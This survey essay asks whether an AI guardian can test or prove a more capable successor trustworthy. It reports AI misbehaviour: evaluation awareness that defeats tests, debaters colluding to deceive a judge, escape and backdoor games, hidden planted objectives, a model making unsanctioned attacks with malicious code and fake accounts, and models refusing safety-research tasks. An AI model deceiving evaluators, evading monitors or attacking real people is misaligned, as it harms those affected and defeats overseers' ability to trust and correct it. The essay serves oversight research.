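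Even a guardian with unlimited time and no internal conflict could not safely try out a successor that has real power. If there is a 20 per cent chance of failure from faults that only such a trial would expose, the chance of success is at most 80 per cent even after a thousand years of study. Conitzer points to recent safety failures that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated, such as reasoning models whose own reasoning leads them to act against their safety training. Researchers found these failures by observing models too weak to stop the researchers from intervening.

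## Testing a successor more capable than its tester

A guardian cannot safely give a successor real power just to see what it does, so it has to test the successor first and use the results to decide whether to give it power. Human developers do the same with their models. In both cases, much of the difficulty comes from the capability gap, δ, between a judge of general ability x and a successor of ability x + δ.

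People who test a superintelligence are far less capable than the system they are testing. A guardian without a deadline can keep the gap small by building a successor only slightly more capable than itself, although some dangers might call for a bigger jump. The gap also varies by task. A guardian could be as good as its successor at checking arithmetic but much worse at predicting how people will react to a speech.

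### Judging an answer and judging a mind

If the successor designs a vaccine, the guardian can test it without trusting the successor. Checking often takes less ability than inventing, so the guardian may be able to judge many things it could not have made. But to approve a handover, the guardian has to predict how the successor will act in a vast number of later situations, when nobody may be able to stop it. That requires judging the successor's mind. A good vaccine is poor evidence about that mind, because a successor with terrible goals might design the same one if it wanted the guardian's job.

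Suppose the guardian starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the successor has bad goals, which makes the odds 0.25 to 1. Suppose also that a successor with good goals passes every test, and that one with bad goals passes each test with probability b, independently of the others. After n passes, the odds that its goals are bad are

0.25 × bⁿ.

A thousand passes reduce the odds to about 1 in 90,000 if b is 0.99, but even a billion passes do not change them if b is 1.

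Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise a test as a test, pushes b towards 1. Researchers have found that some current models can often tell tests from real use and sometimes behave differently when they do. A more capable successor would presumably be better at recognising tests. The tests would also not be independent, since a successor that recognises one will probably recognise the next.

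### How a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note that these methods typically rely on some helpful feature of the problem, for example that it splits into simpler parts or that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

One example of work that people could not reliably supervise is a million lines of extremely complicated code. A judge could ask AI assistants to divide the program into pieces small enough to check, and then check the pieces and how they fit together. This works well if a dangerous program always contains at least one piece that looks dangerous by itself, but badly if the danger comes from how hundreds of harmless-looking pieces combine.

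In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced debaters might instead work together to deceive the judge. This is a serious worry for a guardian that wants to know whether its successor is trustworthy. If two copies of the successor debate that question and both have the same bad goals, neither gains by telling the truth.

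One way to test a method of supervision is to have a judge supervise a stronger system without seeing the right answers, then have someone who knows those answers mark the result. A proposal called sandwiching does this with people, using experts to mark the work of less able judges. The guardian could take the expert's part by having a weakened version of itself supervise an AI of about the guardian's own level, then marking the result. It could learn how well its methods work across a given gap in ability, though always at a lower level of ability than when it supervises its successor.

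### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues measured how supervision fares as the gap grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini", typically the more capable model, tries to defeat it. For each game, they matched every Guard with every Houdini and turned the win rates into Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the Guard's score is g and the Houdini's is h, the Guard wins with probability

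1 / (1 + 10^((h − g)/400)).

With equal scores each side wins half the time, and with the Houdini 400 points ahead the Guard wins one game in eleven.

Each model also has a general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two chatbots' answers people prefer. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level, a model cannot play at all, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above that level, its skill rises in a straight line until it plays perfectly and can't improve further. Models roughly followed this curve in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy.

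They then ran four games that resemble supervision more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the killer among the six players. In Debate, a judge has to pick the debater who is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

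| Game | Who gains more skill from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5 |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4 |

The percentages are estimates rather than counts of games. Engels and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the Guards' and the Houdinis' scores and assumed that neither line levels off. They then calculated the chance of success with the best number of intermediate steps, where each trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. Debate looks much the safest, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. The estimates are generally even lower at larger gaps.

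The games are also crude. Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to deceive but did not train them to do it. Wargames is partly a storytelling exercise, and the narrator reused stock characters. In 12 per cent of the transcripts, the person the AI tries to manipulate is an invented scientist called Dr Anya Sharma. In Backdoor Code, cleverer Houdinis more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot, so the steep line for Houdinis in that game is not evidence that cleverer models deceive better.

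### The size of the gap and the level of the judge

A guardian might face as large a gap as its builders did and still have a better chance, if the judge's own level matters too. The straight lines in Engels and colleagues' model make this easy to work out. Write the Guard's skill as u + mx and the Houdini's as v + k(x + δ), where m and k are the slopes of the two lines. The Guard's lead is then

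g − h = (u − v) + (m − k)x − kδ.

If the slopes are equal, x cancels and only the gap matters. If m is larger than k, as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, raising both players' capability by the same amount helps the Guard. In Backdoor Code k is larger, so the same rise hurts the Guard.

The effect could be large. Suppose a Guard with a general score of 1,000 wins 14 per cent of its games against Houdinis 400 points above it. If the Guard's slope is 1 and the Houdini's is 0.8, a Guard with a score of 2,000 wins 34 per cent against the same gap. If the slopes are the other way round, it wins 5 per cent. (These slopes are invented.)

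So whether the guardian benefits from being a superintelligent judge depends on which of these games its supervision of a successor resembles. Engels and colleagues recommend designing supervision so that general ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini, and the guardian could choose its tests accordingly. But the lines are based on chatbots available in early 2025, and nobody knows whether the same trends continue near the level of a superintelligence.

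The flat top of the curve, where more intelligence no longer helps, may matter more than the slopes. For example, no amount of intelligence beats a perfect player at the counting game. If some tests are like that, a guardian that has mastered them can judge any successor, however wide the gap in capability. Checking a formal proof is the obvious candidate, but no one seems to have mastered working out what another mind wants.

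### Learning from a weaker teacher

Supervision can succeed even when the supervisor makes mistakes, because the stronger system may already know better and only need to understand what the supervisor is after. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tested this hope with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. If the small model scores w, its student s and the copy c, the student has recovered this share of the gap in performance:

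(s − w) / (c − w).

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The results were much poorer for reward modelling, in which a model learns to score chatbot answers as people would. This is discouraging because, of all the tasks, reward modelling comes closest to judging whether behaviour is good.

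Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem could be harder than their experimental version of it. First, a superhuman model will probably understand people well enough to predict what its human teachers would say, including their errors, and could learn to do that instead of the task. GPT-4 may not have understood a small model's errors as well. Second, GPT-4 had already read a great deal of human work as good as the experimenters wanted from it, whereas nobody can show a superhuman model examples of superhuman work. A guardian's successor might be especially good at imitating its teacher, because it might have started as a copy of the guardian.

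*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, supports the idea that the teacher's own level matters. It derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors and traces the main limitations to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to do well on new examples and be confident only as often as it is right. Too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes. A hypothetical calculation also supports the idea. If the best possible score is 90 and the student recovers 80 per cent of the gap between the teacher's score and 90, a teacher who scores 60 produces a student who scores 84, and a teacher who scores 85 produces one who scores 89.

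By 2026, Wen and colleagues' agents had raised the share recovered to 0.97, and Claude Sonnet 5 had made a slightly stronger model safer. In both cases the experimenters could score the result against answers or audits. A guardian can do this only for questions it can already settle, and must hope that success on those carries over to the rest.

Weak-to-strong training also has a deeper limit. It draws out what the stronger model knows, but a successor could know what the guardian wants, answer every question about it correctly, and still have different goals.

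### Looking for a planted goal

Auditors try to judge a model's goals more directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a goal in a language model and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The researchers had first taught it about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

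The losing team in the experiment lacked the model's training data as well as its weights, and the winners' methods included searching that data, so the result doesn't isolate the value of access to the model's internals. The benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used is a cleaner comparison, because the AI agents that did better differed from the others in having descriptions of the model's activations. A guardian would have its successor's weights and all its training data, but human developers have the same access to their own models.

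Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in its activations, even when it reads unrelated text. A goal that formed gradually over the whole of training might not leave such obvious signs. An auditor in an exercise also has good reason to think there is something to find and to keep looking, whereas a guardian would have to decide when to stop. The auditors in 2025 were more capable than the model they audited in most respects that matter here, so their success is little evidence about whether an auditor could find such goals in a model much more capable than itself.

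### What testers could conclude in 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers, which include Claude Mythos 5. The argument draws on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained and tested the new ones. The limitations it lists include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

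METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not credit the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access, so later reviews may reach firmer conclusions.

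A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also gave limited capability as one reason for reassurance about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This is the one reason for thinking a system safe that a guardian can be sure won't apply to its successor, because it needs the successor to be more capable than itself.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates how hard it is to interpret a model's behaviour once the model has views about whether it is being tested. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting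 real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A tester who had only asked the model that question would have misjudged what it would do. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models.

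Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model thinks nothing is real. That seems sensible, particularly when the model reached that belief by bad reasoning, since it could reason just as badly outside a test.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, and AISI found that they more often said they were in a test. Better training or a better ability to recognise tests could explain the drop in attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. If two well-resourced organisations cannot settle this about models that are in many respects no cleverer than their staff, a guardian should not expect to settle it about its successor from behaviour alone.

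Tests can also fail to produce the evidence testers want. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to do some of the work, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the task.

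### What a guardian could do that people could not

A guardian could run far more trials than people can. If a successor makes no serious mistake in n independent trials, and the trials are typical of the situations it will face, the guardian can be 95 per cent confident that the successor's rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. Three billion clean trials would put the limit at one in a billion. A guardian could perhaps read three billion transcripts carefully, which people could not do. Making the trials typical is difficult, because they can include only situations that the guardian can think of and set up. In Conitzer's story about the ants, for example, trials with wild anteaters would not have included a farm, however many were run.

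The guardian could use a simulated world to test its successor in positions that nobody could allow in reality, such as command of every army. But the successor would be more capable than the guardian that built the simulation, and might detect it. The simulation can contain only results that the guardian can calculate, look up or guess. If the successor runs an experiment whose true outcome it can predict and the guardian cannot, it could tell from a wrong result that the world is simulated. The guardian could train the successor entirely inside the simulation, so that it had no knowledge of the real world for comparison, but the system it tested would then have been trained differently from the one it means to put in charge.

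The guardian can restore the successor to the same state after every trial, so the successor cannot use what it learns in one test to prepare for the next. The guardian may also be able to tell from the successor's activations whether the successor believes the situation is real, as Anthropic did when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. It could then discard the tests that the successor saw through. This would reduce b, which helps more than increasing n, but it relies on the guardian reading those beliefs correctly.

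A bad successor that was unsure whether it had left the simulation might even keep behaving well for a while after the handover, out of caution. This safeguard would be unreliable, because the powers the successor received in the handover would probably help it find out.

The guardian's most useful resource may be the partly built versions of its successor. Training produces a long series of them, and the guardian can judge the early ones while they are still weaker than it is. If it tests every version and the successor's goals begin to drift, it will know roughly when the drift started and can study the training that caused it. It might still miss a disposition that appears only once the successor is able to act on it.

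The guardian could also plant faults in some versions of its successor and count how many its auditors find. *AuditBench* (2026) applies the idea to present systems by testing auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. If the auditors found 99 planted goals out of 100, the guardian would have a measured detection rate, which most judgements about a stronger mind lack. The rate would apply only to the kinds of fault the guardian knows how to plant.

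Human developers can do all of these things on a smaller scale, so the guardian's advantage is that it can do more of them and do them better. Much of that advantage is lost if the successor recognises every test, because then b is 1 and more trials add nothing. The guardian would do better with a test that a bad successor fails even if it knows all about it. One such test would be to read the successor's goals from its weights, if the guardian could do that reliably. Another would be a mathematical proof about how the successor makes its choices.

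## Proving that a successor can be trusted

A proof can cover every situation a system might face, whereas a test covers only one. Suppose the last line of a program replaces any output above 10 with 10. Testing a billion inputs would not rule out a larger output on the next one, but reading the last line is enough to prove that no output will ever exceed 10. This proof holds however clever the rest of the program is, even if the program can recognise a test.

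A guardian would like to prove something similar about its successor's choices, including choices in situations the guardian cannot stage or imagine. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein likewise aim for AI systems that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, studied agents that approve a successor only after proving it safe, and found that such an agent has trouble approving even a copy of itself.

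### Trusting choices that nobody can foresee

IBM's programmers did not know which moves their chess program Deep Blue would make against Garry Kasparov. If they could have predicted every move, they could have played as well as it did. But as *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible moves, and could conclude from this that it was trying to win and was good at it.

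According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. Reasoning under this restriction is called Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent may try to prove that all of its successor's actions will be safe, but it cannot check them one by one.

The usual mathematical model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected utility, violates this restriction. Fallenstein and Soares make this point in a technical report introduced by MIRI's *New report* (2015), and therefore review work on agents that reason about their successors through formal proofs. They think real AI systems are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but regard proof as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

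### Löb's theorem

A formal proof system, T, is a fixed list of axioms and rules, so precise that a computer can check whether a proof follows them. An example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Write □φ for "the statement φ has a proof in T". People who use T normally believe that whatever it proves is true, which in symbols is □φ → φ. Löb's theorem (1955) limits how much of this belief T itself can prove:

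if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself. The argument has five steps.

1. Build a sentence L that means "if L has a proof in T, then φ". In symbols, L ↔ (□L → φ). Logicians have a standard technique for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose L has a proof. A computer could check the proof, so T also proves □L, and L and □L together give φ. T can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves □L → □φ.
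3. If T also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is what L means, so T has now proved L.
5. Since that proof can be checked, T proves □L, and step 3 then gives φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T contains no contradiction. A system that could prove this about itself could therefore also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why the predecessor cannot approve its equal

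Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) describes what this means for an AI that builds other AIs. Suppose a predecessor acts only after proving in the proof system T that the action is safe. Building a successor is an action, so it needs a proof too. The successor works the same way but uses a proof system T′. The predecessor could reason as follows about any action a.

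1. The successor takes a only if it has a proof in T′ that a is safe.
2. If T′ proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

The predecessor can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is harder to prove. If T′ is the same system as T, Löb's theorem implies that the predecessor can prove the second line for an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

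Suppose a is the release of a lethal virus. The second line then means only that the release would be safe if T proved it safe. But if the predecessor could prove this line, it could also prove that releasing the virus is safe. A sound proof system cannot prove that, so the predecessor cannot prove the second line for all actions, and the argument fails. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. A human engineer who believed that T was reliable would accept the same argument.

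The argument does work if T′ is weaker. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because the second line is now one of its axioms. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times. After that, the current version uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because a chain of decreasing levels always ends.

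Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. In one mathematical game, a hydra grows new heads whenever the player cuts one off, but the player always wins in the end. The ordinary axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove this for a hydra of any particular size, but not for all sizes at once. Adding an axiom that says whatever the ordinary axioms prove is true makes the general proof possible. A successor without that added axiom would have to prove the result separately for each hydra.

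The limit on rewrites may not matter much in practice, since a guardian that expected fifty handovers could start at T₁₀₀₀. But it would have to choose the starting level in advance, and a small repair might use up as many levels as a major upgrade.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares show that a closely related design has a further problem. To prove that a rewrite is better than staying the same, the machine must establish how well it would do without the rewrite. But it cannot rule out that its proof system contains a contradiction, in which case it might "prove" anything and happen to choose the best possible action. So it cannot prove that any rewrite would do strictly better.

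### The danger of too much trust

An agent cannot solve this problem by adopting an axiom that its own proof system is reliable, because Löb's theorem implies that the system would then be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what could go wrong, which they call the procrastination paradox.

An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave everything as it is, including its own code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that somebody will press it later. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent concludes that it can safely wait. The next version is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

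An agent that uses ZFC cannot trust its next version in this way, so it presses the button. The limitation that stops it from approving a good successor also protects it from a bad argument. Any way around this limitation must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two constructions in which trust does not run out. One uses an endless sequence of equally strong proof systems, each with an axiom that the next one is reliable. The simplest version fails because raising every index by one turns any proof in the first system into a proof in the second. The first system can prove this, so it can prove that its own theorems are reliable, which makes it inconsistent.

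Adding a condition to the axiom repairs the construction. The nth system may rely on the next one only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. An agent can check this for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n at once, which blocks the translation. Unfortunately, the agent also ends up believing that some n does encode such a proof, and therefore that standard set theory is inconsistent.

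The other construction adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the agent does not know. As long as κ is above zero, the agent may replace κ with κ − 1 in anything the system proves and accept the result. If the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the predecessor can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Someone outside the system can choose κ to be as large as they like, but it is unclear what it would mean for a real agent to hold beliefs about κ.

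A third approach restricts which statements the predecessor accepts. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of proof systems that prove only true statements, in which an agent using one system can rely on the next for certain statements. These have the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to t", where a computer could check the condition for each t. Fallenstein and Soares's example is that the AI does not destroy the world up to time t. The predecessor can then justify any number of rewrites, provided that its environment is computable. "The button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form, so the argument for procrastination does not apply. Of all these results, this one looks the most useful to a guardian, because many safety requirements are that something must never happen.

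MIRI also tried to build such a system in software. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. It defines a copy of HOL4's logic inside that logic and proves that certain statements provable in the inner copy are true in the outer one. The proof requires the assumption that a very large infinite set exists. The inner copy cannot use the same assumption to justify a further copy, so a series of self-replacements requires an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions.

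According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein wanted this practical experience because theory alone might give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. The work did reveal difficulties that were not apparent from the theory.

The results also depend on the environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their surroundings, and describes one type of environment where they can. *Vingean Reflection* says that the existing solutions handle the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but are "by no means satisfactory". Their flaws are harder to see because they solve the standard examples.

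### Using probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could instead consider it very likely that its successor's conclusions are true. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed by Christiano and others to avoid the Löbian obstacle runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

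Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use Armstrong's observation to look for positive results. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later versions and so has no motive to change them. *Seeking Collaborators* treats tiling as a requirement for any agent design, and adds that most existing decision theories fail it.

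A decision theory can fail when an agent deals with a being that predicts its choices perfectly. In one example, the being tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average, and one that would refuse gains nothing. Standard theories advise an agent that has just seen heads to refuse, because paying can then only lose it money. But before the toss, the same agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

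Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. If π(o) is the agent's response to an observation o, u is its utility and E is the expected value by its original beliefs, it chooses the action a that maximises

E(u | π(o) = a).

An agent that chooses each response separately can get trapped in a worse set of choices. Suppose it must choose a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, although green twice is better. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself, so any tiling theorem has to assume that such traps don't arise. The paper's most realistic theorem rests on five assumptions.

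| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each change alters the agent's response to one other observation and cannot force further changes |
| Fairness | The world rewards what the agent does, not how it decides |
| Faith in its own maximising | The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available one |
| Coordination | The agent is certain that choosing its responses separately will not lead it into a trap |
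| Self-knowledge | The agent is certain which rule it decides by, though not which action the rule will produce |

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result respects Vinge's principle because the agent need not know its future actions. Demski and colleagues admit that the third assumption nearly violates the principle, since it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call the limits on self-modification severe and present the theorems as sketches. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the third assumption by letting the agent misjudge its later choices, provided the error disappears on average as it learns.

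The theorem could help explain why a guardian would leave its own safeguards unchanged. It helps less with a handover, because a guardian that needs a more capable successor has to change something. The guardian would need a theorem about a successor that makes better predictions and has more actions to choose from.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Paul Christiano doubts that any of this is especially important for safety. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that people have no axiom saying that their own reasoning is reliable. They trust it as far as experience has shown it to be reliable, and an AI could do the same. It could treat its successor's conclusions like a wise colleague's opinion, which is strong evidence but might be outweighed by later evidence. He argues that an AI that shares human values and makes estimates as well as people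 do will value a possible successor correctly, so people can leave the problem to it.

The dispute is partly about how certain the predecessor has to be. If each change has a one in a million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, ten changes carry a risk of about one in 100,000, but a billion independent changes would almost certainly corrupt them. An agent planning a billion changes might well need proofs. Christiano thinks the realistic number is in the tens, because ten improvements of 30 per cent make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and developers can batch many small changes together.

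He also thinks that an error is unlikely to subtly change a system's aims while leaving it working almost exactly as intended, and that older versions can watch newer ones at work. Those points are less reassuring for a guardian, which may be unable to judge a successor that recognises its tests. Solving the Löbian obstacle would not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the successor's ability to mislead.

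Fallenstein and Soares reply to such doubts that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving AI will probably use it when it needs to be very sure of something about a later version. They also expect similar problems to appear in systems that do not use proofs, as the procrastination paradox did. A more cautious comment on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says that the value of the work for building safe AI is "neither obvious nor certain", but that a precisely stated difficulty is rare and worth having.

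A guardian built from a neural network would probably not face the strict form of the obstacle, because it would not need a proof for everything it did. It could use proofs as a tool and, like mathematicians, accept that ZFC is reliable without proving it. Its human builders would have relied on the same unproved belief if they had verified the guardian's code. The obstacle is therefore a reason not to expect complete certainty from a proof, but little reason to think the guardian's task is harder than theirs.

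### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite another theorem, Rice's theorem, as evidence that nobody can verify an AI. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never giving a harmful order. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

No procedure can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless, because it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector of harmful programs. To find out whether a program P ever stops, they could write a new program that runs P in isolation and gives a harmful order once P has finished. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so the detector would reveal whether P stops, whatever program P is.

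However, a guardian needs only one successor that it can prove safe, not a way to judge every possible program. It can design that successor so that its safety can be proved. The program that never outputs more than 10 is an example of such a design, because its last line guarantees the limit whatever the earlier lines do. A guardian that rejects every design without a proof will reject some safe ones, but it loses only time by doing so.

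Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A neural network that reads a text of fixed length and produces one answer always stops, and in principle someone could check every input. But a network that reads 100,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible inputs, which is too many to check, so a proof would have to use some regularity in the weights. Trained networks may contain few regularities that a proof could use, and that would give the guardian a reason to build its successor in some other way.

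### Proof is becoming more practical

Until recently, the labour required for formal proof was a serious objection to using it. Every step has to be explicit enough for a computer to check, and experts could spend years on one long argument. Amin (2026) writes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that this is changing because proof-checking programs are becoming practical at large scale, and language models can propose changes to a system together with proofs that the changes meet its requirements.

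Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof, because a small program checks every step. A guardian could therefore ask its successor to prove a theorem about the successor's own code, and the check would be just as reliable if the successor were far more capable than the guardian and wanted to deceive it.

Amin applies this idea to programs that change themselves. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change together with a proof that the change obeys a given policy. A gate admits the change only if the proof passes the checker. Amin built an example in which a program can alter the rules of the language it is written in, as long as everything that worked before still gives the same result. The gate admitted a rule that treats a number in front of others as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while 1 + 2 still gives 3. It rejected a rule that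 would have doubled every numerical result. The program can also change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up.

This kind of gate partly answers Pu and colleagues' worry about changes to the improvement mechanism, since those changes would need a proof too. But Amin's policy would be too strict for a handover, because a more capable successor is supposed to decide some old questions differently. The guardian would need a policy that allowed decisions to change only for the better.

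The builders of a superintelligence would presumably also have AI systems that write proofs, so easier proofs do not clearly give the superintelligence an advantage over them.

### Stating what to prove

The checker can confirm that a proof establishes a certain statement, but not that it is the right statement to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but there is no accepted formal version of "the successor has the right goals." If a successor with bad goals wrote its own proof, it would have a strong incentive to look for loopholes in whatever version the guardian chose.

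In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent compares a proposed action with a safe default, such as doing nothing, and takes the action only if it can prove that the expected utility is at least as high. Before it can prove this, the agent needs a definition of expected utility in the language of set theory, which contains essentially everything it knows about the world. A guardian would have to solve most of the alignment problem to write that definition.

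The guardian has one advantage over its human builders here, which is that it is a program, so a formal statement can refer to it exactly. It could try to prove that the successor will never do anything the guardian would reject after a year of study. This would prove only fidelity to the guardian, so any mistake in the guardian's own goals would carry over. The proof also might not protect against a successor that learned to describe its plans so persuasively that the guardian approved of things it should have rejected.

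Even when the statement to be proved is well chosen, the proof covers only the code. Suppose someone proves that the program in a hospital pump never orders more than 5 milligrams of a drug per hour. The patient is safe only if the motor delivers what the program orders, the bag contains the right drug and 5 milligrams is a safe dose for that person. These are claims about the physical world, which people have to establish by measurement. The safety of a successor that acts throughout the world would depend on many such claims, including some about what people will do. The successor's concepts may also differ from those in the statement, in which case a theorem about "harm" would no longer cover everything the guardian meant by the word.

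The guardian can make more progress by proving narrower properties. It might prove that the successor's program stops when it receives a command signed with a certain key, or that no update takes effect without a signature. Such properties are precise enough to state mathematically, and they suit a guardian that defers to people. But the proof would not cover the people who hold the key, so a successor that obeys every signed command could still persuade them never to send the command to stop.

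## Whether training gives the successor the intended goals

A successor could provably obey signed commands without caring about people. Unless the guardian can write its goals directly into a program, the successor will have to learn them, probably through training, and it may learn other goals that fit the training equally well.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key.

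The experimenters then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it noticed the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them.

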